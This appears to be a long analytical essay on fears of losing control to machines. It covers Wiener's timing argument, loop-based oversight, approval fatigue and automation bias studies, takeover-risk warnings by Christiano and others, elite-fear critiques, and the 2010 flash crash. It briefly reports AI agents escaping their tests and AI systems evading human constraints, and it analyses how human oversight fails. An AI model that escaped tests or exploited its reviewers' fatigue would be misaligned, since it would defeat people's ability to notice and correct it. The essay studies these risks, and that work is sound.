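# Fears of losing control to machines that surpass human speed and intelligence in computing, finance and warfare

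## What is feared, and how people lose control of a fast machine

People who fear losing control to machines worry that a computer system will act faster or reason better than the people responsible for it, leaving them unable to notice, judge or stop its actions in time to prevent harm. In finance, the standard example is now the crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and then mostly recovered in well under an hour. In computing, it is the AI agents (systems that use software tools to carry out a task in many steps, without approval of each step) that escaped from their tests in 2026. In warfare, it is Maven, the software that speeds up the US military's choice of targets.

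### Wiener's argument

The worry is much older than any of these. Its clearest early statement is *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, a 1960 article in *Science* by Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines.

Wiener argued that people can lose control of a machine they built because it acts faster than they can understand what it is doing. He was answering the common view that builders can change a machine's course whenever they like, since nothing comes out of a machine that nobody put in. He accepted that people may well be able, in principle, to understand every part of a machine's behaviour sooner or later. But over a limited range of tasks, machines already worked far faster than people, so people might not understand what a machine was doing until long after it had finished,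 when criticism would be too late to prevent a disaster. To prevent one, human understanding has to keep pace with the machine. Similarly, a driver with working brakes and full authority over the car can still hit a wall in the time it takes to see it and react.

People can also lose control of a machine they are able to switch off, if they learn too late that they should. Wiener compared the operator of a fast machine to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles and motor nerves may be sound but who falls over because no signal reports the position of the limbs. He also described a bottle factory that its owner has programmed for maximum output. The owner may go bankrupt, with a stock of unsaleable bottles, before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. The factory is slow by electronic standards, but it still makes bottles faster than its owner can learn that they are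 not selling. Wiener said this difficulty arises whenever two controllers on very different time scales act together, whichever of them is faster. He concluded that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it is running, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want, "and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

Arthur Samuel, who had written the IBM checkers program that Wiener used as an illustration, replied in *Science* that September. He wrote that a machine "does not possess a will" and that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified (Today in Science History reprints the passage). He may be right, but his reply does not answer the point about timing, because the bottle factory has no will either and carries out its owner's instructions exactly.

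Discussions of machines that "surpass" people tend to blur two problems: a machine may act too fast for its supervisor to check, or make decisions she cannot judge. In the first case, she could spot a mistake in an hour but has only a second. In the second, the extra hour doesn't help, because she cannot tell a good move from a bad one however long she looks. Pausing the machine therefore helps only if she could judge its decisions given more time. Wiener thought speed alone was dangerous enough, since a machine could exceed people at a task without being more intelligent than them in any way. Edge's *A Crisis of Control*, an essay on modern software, goes further and attributes the risk to great speed combined with no understanding at all. Wiener also foresaw the problem of judgement. The checkers program adjusted its strategy from the record of earlier games, and after 10 to 20 hours of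 play and training it could beat the man who had programmed it. Wiener argued that this kind of learning leaves the designer and operator without any effective grasp of how the machine reaches its conclusions.

### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers and soldiers describe the supervisor's position relative to a loop, the repeating cycle of taking in information, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action before the machine takes it. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the machine acts and no person can intervene in time. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* roughly matches "in the loop" to what the Pentagon calls semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" to operator-supervised ones. The Congressional Research Service's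 *Defense Primer* applies "out of the loop" to weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets with no further human intervention.

These labels describe the formal arrangement. If the machine becomes fast enough, a person on the loop is effectively out of it, because they can no longer intervene in time, even with the same screen and stop button.

The phrase "human in the loop" is also used loosely. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace it to three separate traditions: aviation, where the person is there to prevent harm; autonomous weapons, where the person authorises consequential actions; and machine learning, where the person's responses help to train the system. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's summary, the US directive on autonomous weapons calls for designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate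 levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not set a human in the loop as its standard. Yet a Pentagon statement in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* cites the same directive to support the claim that a human operator "has always been in the loop".

### Four ways oversight fails

According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a reviewer needs usable evidence, time to assess it, the authority to intervene and a way to change the outcome, and without these approval is a formality. People who have the authority and the means to intervene can still lose oversight if the machine acts too fast, makes too many decisions to review or makes decisions that are too hard to judge, or if they trust it too much.

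Wiener's concern was speed. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software that AI models write and test, turns that concern into a practical requirement that the time available for a decision exceed the time a competent reviewer needs. When there is too little time, the paper advises people to stop pretending that anyone is approving the action and to confine the machine within limits set in advance.

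People can lose control when there are too many actions to review, even if each decision is slow and simple. Suppose a reviewer can check two actions a minute and a machine proposes four. After an hour 120 actions are waiting, and the newest of them will wait another hour. In practice people stop reading rather than let the queue grow. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of AI agents damaging users' files and found that failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, actions had gone through on automatic approval, which some users chose to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt displayed a command but not what it would do to the files, so even a conscientious user had little information to judge it by. The habit of approving actions without reading them is usually called approval fatigue. According to *The 2026 Singapore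 Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the AI companies Anthropic and Perplexity both identify it as a core vulnerability, and researchers at Google DeepMind expect attackers to induce it deliberately.

Some decisions are hard to judge well even when there are few of them. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six programming tasks each to complete with an AI coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code contained a silent defect, meaning that it passed the automatic checks but broke a stated requirement or failed on an unusual case. Although the researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions, participants missed 43 of 71 silent defects, and in 34 of those 43 cases they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Beginners resolved 16.7% of the defects,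 intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced ones 57.1%, though the advanced group had only seven people. Participants also spent longer on tasks in which they caught the defect, averaging 10.8 minutes against 5.8 when they missed it, although some of the extra time must have gone on repairing it.

Participants paid closer attention after a visible failure, but only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a task in which the checks had failed, but only 1 of 11 when there was one correct task in between. The numbers are small. The tasks also varied in difficulty, but the pattern held when the researchers adjusted for that.

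### Trusting the machine too much

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output and to miss problems it has not flagged. It produces errors of commission, in which people act on bad advice, and errors of omission, in which they fail to act because no alert came. Wiener described something similar in *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview with U.S. News & World Report. Asked whether computers might get the upper hand, he replied that the danger was "essentially intellectual laziness".

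One of the clearest measurements of how people respond to advice they believe is a machine's comes from medicine. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and rate each on the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. Moderately experienced radiologists fell from 81.3% to 24.8%, and very experienced ones fell less, from 82.3% to 45.5%. There was no real AI product, and the experimenters chose how often the suggestions were wrong, so the results do not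 predict how many cancers a hospital would miss.

Whether training protects people is less clear. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. Those given error-free advice from ChatGPT scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, while those given advice with planted errors in half the cases scored 73.3%. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show how much the course helped.

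*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives more hopeful results. The study asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile within seconds, and then showed them advice, some of it wrong. On the easier rounds with an AI adviser, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials, against 9.0% for 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The public data dated from 2022 and the cadet data from 2025, and the design could not detect errors of omission, such as missing a threat because the screen shows no warning. Still, the study is decent evidence that the strength of the bias varies a good deal with who is using the system and how they have been trained.

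The EU's AI Act names this bias and requires overseers of high-risk systems to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on the output, as quoted in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Awareness may be a weak defence, given how confident the programmers in Dissanayake's study were. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* offers a stricter test, under which an operator who never overrules a machine with a known error rate is not reviewing its output.

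### What a late stop costs

A simple rule connects these failures. If a machine does harm at a steady rate, then

harm before the stop = rate of harm × (time to notice + time to decide + time to act).

Suppose a faulty trading program loses $2 million a minute. The staff need four minutes to notice, five to agree that it is a fault and one to shut the program down, so the firm loses $20 million. If the program made the same bad trades twice as fast and the staff still took ten minutes, the firm would lose $40 million. It would also lose $40 million with the original program if the manager who can authorise a shutdown were hard to find and the response took 20 minutes. The loss is the rate multiplied by the response time, so doubling either one doubles the loss. A firm that makes its program ten times as fast has to cut its response from ten minutes to one to keep the loss at $20 million.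 People cannot keep responding faster, and past some speed only an automatic stop is quick enough.

The faster a machine runs, the more harm it can do before someone corrects a mistake. When it makes many decisions, people take longer to notice a bad one, and when the problem is difficult, they take longer to decide what to do. People who trust the machine too much may not notice a problem until the harm is obvious. Automation also has a slower effect. The more the machine does, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are when they have to step in. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983, and Mitchell and colleagues now see it in AI agents.

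The rule assumes that harm builds up at a steady rate. When one error sets off others, each extra minute does more harm than the last. But if the harm comes from a single irreversible act, such as a missile launch, stopping the machine afterwards doesn't help. Only a check beforehand can, which is the best argument for having a person approve the machine's actions ("in the loop") rather than supervise it and step in when needed ("on the loop").

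### Why competitors hand over control anyway

People who know these risks still delegate to machines, largely because of competition. Suppose two trading firms have programs that spot the same underpriced share. At one firm, a trader must approve the purchase, which takes two seconds. The other firm's program buys within a thousandth of a second and gets the share every time. The first firm's check would save it money on the rare day when the program goes wrong, but the firm loses trades on every other day. The faster firm does not bear the full cost of its accidents, because some of the damage falls on others in the market. Each firm therefore has good reason to drop the check, even if both would prefer a market in which everybody kept it. Caution by one firm does not solve this problem, but a rule that binds both might.

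The logic applies only where being first decides who wins, and plenty of work is not like that. A bank making a thirty-year loan, for example, gains little from deciding a second sooner. Waiting for a person can also be the more dangerous choice, as when a missile is already in the air.

The pressure to act faster is hardest to escape in war, because the losing side may not get another chance. Kahn and colleagues report encouraging results but warn that the need to decide faster could lead officers to delegate to systems they know introduce errors, at a time when the United States, China and Russia are all trying to shorten the interval between detecting a target and firing on it. The pressure also affects policy. In June 2026 President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the Office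 of Senator Ruben Gallego. In a letter to the defence secretary a week later, Gallego (2026) objected to any revision that would shorten testing or limit commanders' ability to exercise judgement over the use of force.

The same reasoning appears outside warfare. Before their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI about times they had accepted its work without checking it. A graduate student told them that others were using AI tools and that "if we do not use AI tools, we will be behind." Another interviewee said that AI made the work faster and that their own coding skills were getting rusty.

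## Who holds the fear, and whether it is an elite one

The fear is older than the computer. In 1863 Samuel Butler, then a sheep farmer in New Zealand and later a novelist, wrote a letter, "Darwin among the Machines", to a Christchurch newspaper. He argued that machines were improving much faster than animals had ever evolved, and that people would end up in the position of horses and dogs, well fed and well treated but not in charge. This would happen without the machines having to attack anyone, because people would come to depend on them so completely that they spent their lives tending them. Butler, who may have been half joking, called on his readers to destroy every machine at once, and added that if they found this impossible, their servitude had already begun.

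A century later Wiener explained more exactly how people might lose control: an operator could learn too late what the machine was doing. In 1965 I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken codes with Alan Turing during the war, described another way. He argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so people might never need to invent anything again, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

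By 2000 some people who built computers for a living shared the worry. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, argued in *Wired* that robots, engineered organisms and nanotechnology were more dangerous than earlier weapons because they could copy themselves and so multiply a single mistake. He wanted researchers to give up some lines of work, and admitted that his own software might be helping to build what he feared.

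The warnings became famous in the 2010s, mainly because famous people were giving them. Stephen Hawking told the BBC in 2014 that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". Elon Musk compared building it to summoning a demon, and Bill Gates said he didn't understand why some people were not concerned. When Musk said in 2017 that AI was more dangerous than North Korea, Finlay and Cianciolo (2017), in *We Should Be as Scared of Artificial Intelligence as Elon Musk Is*, disagreed about the short term, since a nuclear war would kill millions. Their longer-term worry, which was close to Butler's, was that machines were taking over decisions about loans, insurance and hiring piece by piece, without anybody planning it.

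Politicians took up the subject late. Three leaders raised concerns about AI at the UN General Assembly's high-level week in 2017, and 135 did in 2026, according to a UN envoy quoted in Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

### What the speakers of autumn 2026 asked for

Paul Christiano, who developed the now standard method of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers, gave the bluntest warning of the autumn. He delivered three lectures in Toronto from 9 to 11 November, in a series hosted by the computer scientist and Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano began by saying there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and "call the shots", and that anyone who wanted to stop them, including Donald Trump,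 would have as little effect as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

Christiano put the chance at "something like a coin flip" over three years if development continues as fast as possible. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) describes an interview a week later in which he put the chance for the next year alone at about 10%. A steady 10% a year would add up to about 27% over three years, so the coin-flip estimate depends on the danger growing and on nobody slowing down. Christiano does say that much of the risk lies further out. Both numbers are one expert's judgement, and there is no record of past takeovers to check them against.

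Christiano argues that if AI could go from moderate effects to superhuman ability in a few months, governments and companies need the means to stop before they have a reason to. He therefore wants developers to slow down now, "until we actually have the infrastructure to slow down later" (Gibbs 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). That means not training bigger and smarter models for the time being. He also wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can prevent theft, which he thinks would take at least months. Otherwise a rival country could steal the methods and race ahead, and a US company that saw its models going wrong would feel unable to stop. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but said he was speaking as a private citizen, and he conceded that few people share his view.

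Hinton worried more about judgement than timing. Field (2026) reports in *‘Sock puppets’* that he compared people supervising a far more intelligent system to "a five-year-old child" supervising a very tough adult. He also said that he and his colleagues had assumed throughout their careers that it would be good if neural networks became more intelligent than people. He now thinks that superintelligence is closer than he ever believed and that nobody knows how to control it.

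On 30 November the UK prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AI might be approaching a point where it could improve itself with little or no human involvement. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists what he wants from other countries: AI that people can correct when it goes wrong, openness from developers about risks and incidents, checks by independent experts, and assurance that AI serves the public good. He hopes to turn these into a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that his evidence came partly from Britain's AI Security Institute, which told him that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful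 systems.

A week earlier, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called for an international framework for managing AI risks. He wanted countries to develop it within a year, with independent oversight and more openness about serious incidents and near misses (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). His envoy said the framework would be neither a treaty nor a regulation. Guterres was firmer about weapons, telling the Security Council the next day that people must keep control of "life-and-death decisions" and asking for negotiations on a binding agreement on lethal autonomous weapons (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

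The Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published a similar warning on 16 November. 青原 (Qing Yuan, 2026), in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"), writes that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion AI might develop unexpected goals and could even threaten human survival. Qing Yuan also warns that military command systems are shortening the time for decisions, so an algorithm's misjudgement could quickly escalate a conflict.

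*携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026), published on the journal's website, 求是网, summarises the essay's proposals. They include monitoring, early warning, emergency response and firm red lines to keep AI under human control at all times. They also include room for industry to experiment, freedom for each country to choose its own rules, and opposition to overstretching the idea of national security. In the essay itself, Qing Yuan complains of unilateral export controls. A Chinese official could accept all the essay's claims about survival and still want more advanced chips.

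People who agree that humans must stay in control still disagree greatly about what to do. Christiano wants companies to stop work they are doing now. Burnham, Guterres and Qing Yuan want rules and institutions that would let governments see what is happening and step in, and none of the three asked for a general halt.

### The fear of being outranked

These warnings come from a prime minister, the head of the UN, a party journal and two of the most respected people in their field. Critics have long suspected that the fear appeals to such people because of their position. In *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*, published in The New York Times in 2016, the researcher Kate Crawford argued that the loudest warnings about superintelligence came from affluent white men, for whom the biggest threat was perhaps a machine that might replace them at the top. Ordinary software was already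 harming other people. Some programs, for example, rated black defendants as more likely to reoffend. Her complaint was largely that a distant danger to the powerful was drawing attention away from these existing harms.

Stephen Cave, a philosopher at Cambridge, gave a historical explanation a year later in the Aeon essay *Intelligence: a history*. He argued that Western thinkers since Plato, with his philosopher-kings, had believed intelligence qualified people to rule. Aristotle used differences in reason to justify slavery, and later writers used them to justify colonial rule and the subordination of women. A man brought up on this idea has reason to dread a more intelligent machine, because by his own standard it would be entitled to rule him. People who had been ruled on those grounds might be less inclined to assume that intelligence and domination go together.

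The novelist Ted Chiang made a different argument in BuzzFeed News in 2017, using Musk's example of an AI that is told to pick strawberries and covers the world in strawberry fields. Chiang pointed out that critics describe technology companies in the same way, as pursuing growth single-mindedly with no regard for the damage. On his account, executives who imagine a ruthless machine are picturing their own business with more power, a projection that doesn't require them to fear for their rank. Zhong Yan (钟言, 2026) reports in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?") that Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has also called the idea of an AI takeover largely a projection of human behaviour onto machines.

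Vanity may also explain the fear. The psychologist Love (2016), in *Fear Humans, Not Artificial Intelligence*, suggested that the doomsday vision "feeds egos" because it turns business leaders into people who decide the fate of humanity and lets ordinary programmers believe they are doing more than matching advertisements with cat videos. He thought AI was much more likely to cause disaster through incompetence than malice. In his example, a system guarding the US nuclear arsenal mistakes a reactor accident for a Soviet attack, then ignores the president's order to stand down because it takes the tremor in his voice as a sign of coercion. Love offered this as a reason not to fear evil machines, but it also describes people losing control of a machine that is neither malicious nor more intelligent than they are.

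### Why the explanation is not a refutation

These critics may be right about why some people are afraid, but a person's motive for fear is not evidence of whether the danger is real. Wiener's bottle factory goes bankrupt whether its owner is proud or humble. Similarly, a landlord may worry about fire only because he would lose the rent, but his tenants still need to check whether the wiring is faulty.

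Motive matters when we have to take someone's word. Few people can check Christiano's 10% the way anyone can check an argument about response times, so it is fair to ask what might bias his estimate up or down. The same question applies to people who play the danger down. Executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have called for a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead at full speed, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). Nvidia would sell fewer chips in a slowdown. President Trump was also playing down the risk in September 2026, as CNA's *UN chief sounds alarm on AI risk after Trump plays it down* (2026) reports.

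That split is evidence against the theory that fear of AI comes with high rank. If the theory were right, the president of the United States and the head of the leading chip company should be among the people who fear AI most. The split is consistent with a weaker version, in which rank affects which dangers people notice and talk about, and Crawford's argument requires only that version.

### Whether the public shares it

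Surveys find more concern about AI in general among ordinary people than among experts, the opposite of what we would expect if the fear belonged to an elite. The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 US adults and 1,013 US-based AI experts in 2024 and published the comparison in April 2025. It found that 51% of the adults and 15% of the experts were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. It also found that 17% of the adults and 56% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years.

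The answer "more concerned than excited" does not distinguish a parent worried about homework from a researcher worried about human extinction. The two groups did agree when Pew asked about control, with 55% of the adults and 57% of the experts wanting more say over how AI is used in their own lives. But someone who wants to keep an algorithm out of her job application does not necessarily fear that nobody could switch it off.

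In an autumn 2025 poll of about 2,000 US adults by the Future of Life Institute, 64% thought that developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. The institute campaigns for restrictions on advanced AI, and few people would reject a condition like "safe and controllable", so the figure probably overstates how much respondents had worried about the matter beforehand. Even so, the result makes it unlikely that only billionaires are concerned.

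The closest thing to a poll of elites is the World Economic Forum's annual risk survey, which draws on more than 1,300 experts and leaders from business, government, universities and elsewhere. In the 2026 edition, they ranked "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" 30th among risks over the next two years and fifth over the next ten. The category covers almost any kind of harm, so some respondents may have been thinking of unemployment or faulty medical advice rather than loss of control. Even so, these influential people did not see AI as an urgent danger compared with war or trade conflict. They answered before the incidents of summer 2026, and the next edition's results may differ.

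The surveys are good evidence that worry about AI is not confined to an elite. They are much weaker evidence that the public specifically fears being unable to notice, judge or stop a machine in time, because hardly any included a question about it.

### Harm to everyone and loss of position

The two fears differ in whether they would persist if the machine did the job well and nobody got hurt. An executive who would still object to a system that ran her company better than she does is afraid for her position. If she would object only because it might bankrupt the company before anyone noticed, she is afraid of harm. Most people probably feel some of both.

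Several of the autumn's speakers also feared losing position, though to other people rather than to machines. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) quotes Guterres describing AI as "the biggest transfer of power in the history of humankind". He meant a transfer from states and governing institutions to a small number of companies and individuals, and he said that the UN and other post-war institutions were not equipped for it. Burnham similarly insisted that "elected governments" must shape AI's future. A prime minister has an interest in saying this, and so do voters, because they can remove a prime minister but not the head of an AI company.

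The two fears are especially hard to separate in war. In *The velocity of war and why faster isn't always smarter*, Owen, a former British intelligence officer, draws on the French theorist Paul Virilio, for whom power belongs to whoever can move fastest from identifying a target to striking it. On that view, a commander whose enemy decides faster both loses status and endangers the people he defends. Owen concludes that technological progress should slow down, which suggests he is concerned with more than his side's rank.

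Ordinary workers also fear for their positions. In the Pew survey, 64% of the public but only 39% of the experts expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years. The graduate student who told Dissanayake and colleagues that people who don't use AI will fall behind had a similar worry. So even the fear of being outranked by a machine is not limited to people at the top, although they have more status to lose.

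Christiano's account combines the two on a larger scale. He thinks many people would probably die during or soon after a takeover, but says that even if nobody died, it would end "human sovereignty and self-determination". That loss of position would affect the whole species, a cleaner as much as a chief executive. Cave's critics of hierarchy could reply that the cleaner already had little sovereignty, though she might still prefer human rulers because people have sometimes managed to overthrow them.

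### Who gains from the warning

Companies can profit from frightening people about their own products. A warning that a model might overpower a government also implies that the model is extremely capable, which may appeal to investors. And if the danger is that great, governments will want help from whoever understands it. The Inquirer opinion article *AI’s greatest risk* argues that US talk of existential risk casts American technology giants as "both sources of danger and essential partners in control". Csernatoni (2026) raises the same concern from a defence policy perspective in *Humanity’s Promethean Gap with AI*. Outsiders can investigate an incident only as far as the companies share their data, so the companies keep much of the power to define the risk, and their calls for a slower pace could become "performative restraint".

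Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that people have accused his company of hype and of trying to capture its regulators. He then argues that developers must slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up. A cynic could note that if every company slows down equally, the ones in front stay in front. But a company that wanted only to sell its products would have good reason to reassure customers, and warnings like Amodei's invite regulators to restrict what it can sell. A company seeking profit could therefore have reason either to issue such warnings or to avoid them, and knowing that it seeks profit does not show which reason is stronger.

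Critics have a stronger case when they point out that many of those who voice the fear also build or deploy the systems. Amodei runs one of the leading developers, and Christiano helps to oversee another. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told the Barbados summit that AI was in some ways "moving faster than the speed of safety", and in the same message called for it to spread faster, especially in poorer countries. The usual defence is that if careful people stop, careless or hostile ones will carry on. Amodei argues that not building AI would leave it to authoritarian powers, but Christiano warned in Toronto that the reasoning "if I don't do this, someone else will" produces a race to the bottom. Even when it is sincere, the defence is convenient, because it allows everyone who believes it to continue.

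A better test of sincerity is whether the speaker would accept a check he does not control. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes that a citizens' assembly, independent of companies and national governments, should decide how fast development goes. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, was asked whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency. She said yes, and that the power to say "No more" should be a condition of the sale.

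Mottley leads a country that buys advanced AI but has little influence over how others build it. Many poorer countries are in a worse position. High-income countries have 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents and low-income countries have six, according to World Bank figures that the UN envoy cited before the summit. People in low-income countries have little standing in the AI industry to lose, but if a system fails there, they will be among the last to find out and the least able to stop it.

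## The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the main US share indices fell 5 to 6% in about four and a half minutes and regained most of the loss within about 15 minutes. No news explained the fall or the recovery. Exchanges record every trade, so investigators could work out what each group of traders had done, often second by second, but they still disagree about the cause.

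### How an automated market works

In an automated market, the exchange's computer keeps an order book, a list of offers to buy and sell at stated prices, and makes a trade whenever a buyer's price meets a seller's. Someone in a hurry to sell takes the best price any buyer is offering. A large seller soon uses up the best offers and has to accept worse ones, so the price falls. Market makers keep trade going by offering both to buy and to sell. They earn the small gap between their two prices and try to avoid holding much of what they trade. High-frequency traders often do the same, using programs that place and cancel orders within fractions of a second, but they also make money by reacting to changes before slower traders do.

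The crash began in index futures, contracts whose value follows a share index. They let investors bet on the whole market, or insure against a fall in it, without trading the shares of hundreds of companies. The most important was the E-mini, which follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies and trades only on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). One contract was worth about $55,000 that day. The E-mini's price usually moves before share prices do.

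### From 2:32 to 3:00

Staff of two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published a joint account of the crash at the end of September 2010. *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reprints most of its summary. The market was already fragile, as investors had been worried about the Greek debt crisis since the morning. By 2:30 p.m. in New York, offers to buy E-minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion.

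At 2:32 a fund company, which officials identified to The New York Times as Waddell & Reed, began to sell 75,000 E-minis worth about $4.1 billion to hedge shares it owned. Its program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and the sale took 20 minutes. On an earlier occasion, when the company had combined manual orders with programs that considered price and time, the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours to sell.

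High-frequency traders were among the first buyers, and they built up a holding of about 3,300 contracts. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of them, and the E-mini fell about 3%. Too few long-term investors wanted to buy, so the high-frequency traders began selling contracts to one another. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holding grew by only about 200. By then the offers to buy had shrunk to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level, and the price fell another 1.7% in 15 seconds.

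At 2:45:28 the exchange's computer paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues explain in *The Flash Crash* (2017) that such a pause starts when a chain of waiting orders would otherwise push the price too far at once, which for the E-mini meant more than six index points. Traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but no trades could take place. The exchange then reopened trading with an auction, and the price steadied and began to rise. Such pauses were fairly routine, with 77 across all CME contracts in 2010.

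Individual shares kept falling. Traders who bought the cheap futures had been selling shares at the same time, which spread the selling pressure to the stock market. At about 2:45, many firms' share-trading programs stopped automatically because prices had moved beyond preset limits. Firms had built in these stops so that staff could assess the market before trading resumed, and staff now had to decide whether the prices were real or a data error, and whether the exchanges would later cancel the trades. Some feared that there had been a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. A significant number of firms withdrew altogether. Others went back to trading by hand, but volume had risen almost tenfold and they could keep up with only some of their shares.

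Sell orders were then filled at stub quotes, placeholder prices far from market value that market makers posted because the rules required them always to quote something. Shares in the consulting company Accenture had been trading at about $40. According to a paper issued within days by CME Group, which owns the futures exchange, Accenture shares sold for one cent at 2:47:54, more than two minutes after the futures had begun to recover. The New York Stock Exchange had slowed trading in Accenture, but orders went to other exchanges that had not.

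By about 3:00 most prices were back to normal. The exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades, but only those made at prices at least 60% away from those of 2:40, so an investor who had sold at half price still bore the loss.

### Why the selling sped up

Trading volume counts trades, and the same contract can trade many times without any new investor wanting it. A rule that ties selling to volume makes a seller wait when the market is quiet, but it can also speed up selling when demand has not risen.

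Suppose ordinary investors trade 1,000 contracts a minute. The program sells 9% of that, or 90, in the next minute. If the buyers keep those 90, total volume rises to 1,090, and the program's sales soon settle at about 99 a minute. But if fast traders buy the 90 and pass them among themselves ten times, volume rises to 1,000 + 90 + 900 = 1,990, and the program sells 179 in the following minute. If the fast traders pass each new batch around ten times as well, the program sells 267 in the minute after that, and then 354, even though the number of investors who want to own the contracts has not changed.

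Each contract sold in this example adds 11 to the volume, and 9% of 11 is 0.99, so every sale leads to almost one more sale a minute later. If traders resell the contracts slightly more often, each sale leads to more than one further sale, and the selling accelerates until the order is complete. An instruction to stop after a 2% fall in price would have stopped this feedback, as would selling at a fixed pace. Selling 75,000 contracts evenly over five hours would have meant 250 a minute, whereas the program averaged about 3,750.

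### The dispute over causes

The regulators thought this circle had operated on 6 May. In their account, fast traders' reselling raised the volume, and the program responded by selling faster into a market that had not yet absorbed its earlier sales. *Flash crash report is superficial and disappointing*, a blog post published days later, called that link "pure speculation". It also criticised the report because most of its data on single shares came at one-minute intervals, too coarse to show whether prices fell before or after the buyers left. Both criticisms are fair, but the post is less convincing when it suggests that trouble began after a sale of only 3,300 contracts. That was the number the fast traders still held, and by 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000.

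According to the regulators' own summary, the program sold its other 40,000 contracts between 2:45 and about 2:51, at more than twice its earlier pace, while the price was rising fast. This complicates their account more, because it means the sale alone cannot explain the crash. The selling did its damage earlier, when there were hardly any buyers.

In a statement on the report, CME Group (2010) said that its markets "functioned properly" and that the large order was genuine hedging. The exchange has an interest in saying so, though its trading pause did work as designed. In *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) concluded that there was "no one culprit" and that links between markets had made the crash worse. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012) describes a similar view of these links from the economists Cespa and Foucault, who theorize that thin trading makes prices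 less informative, which further reduces trading and spreads the problem to other securities.

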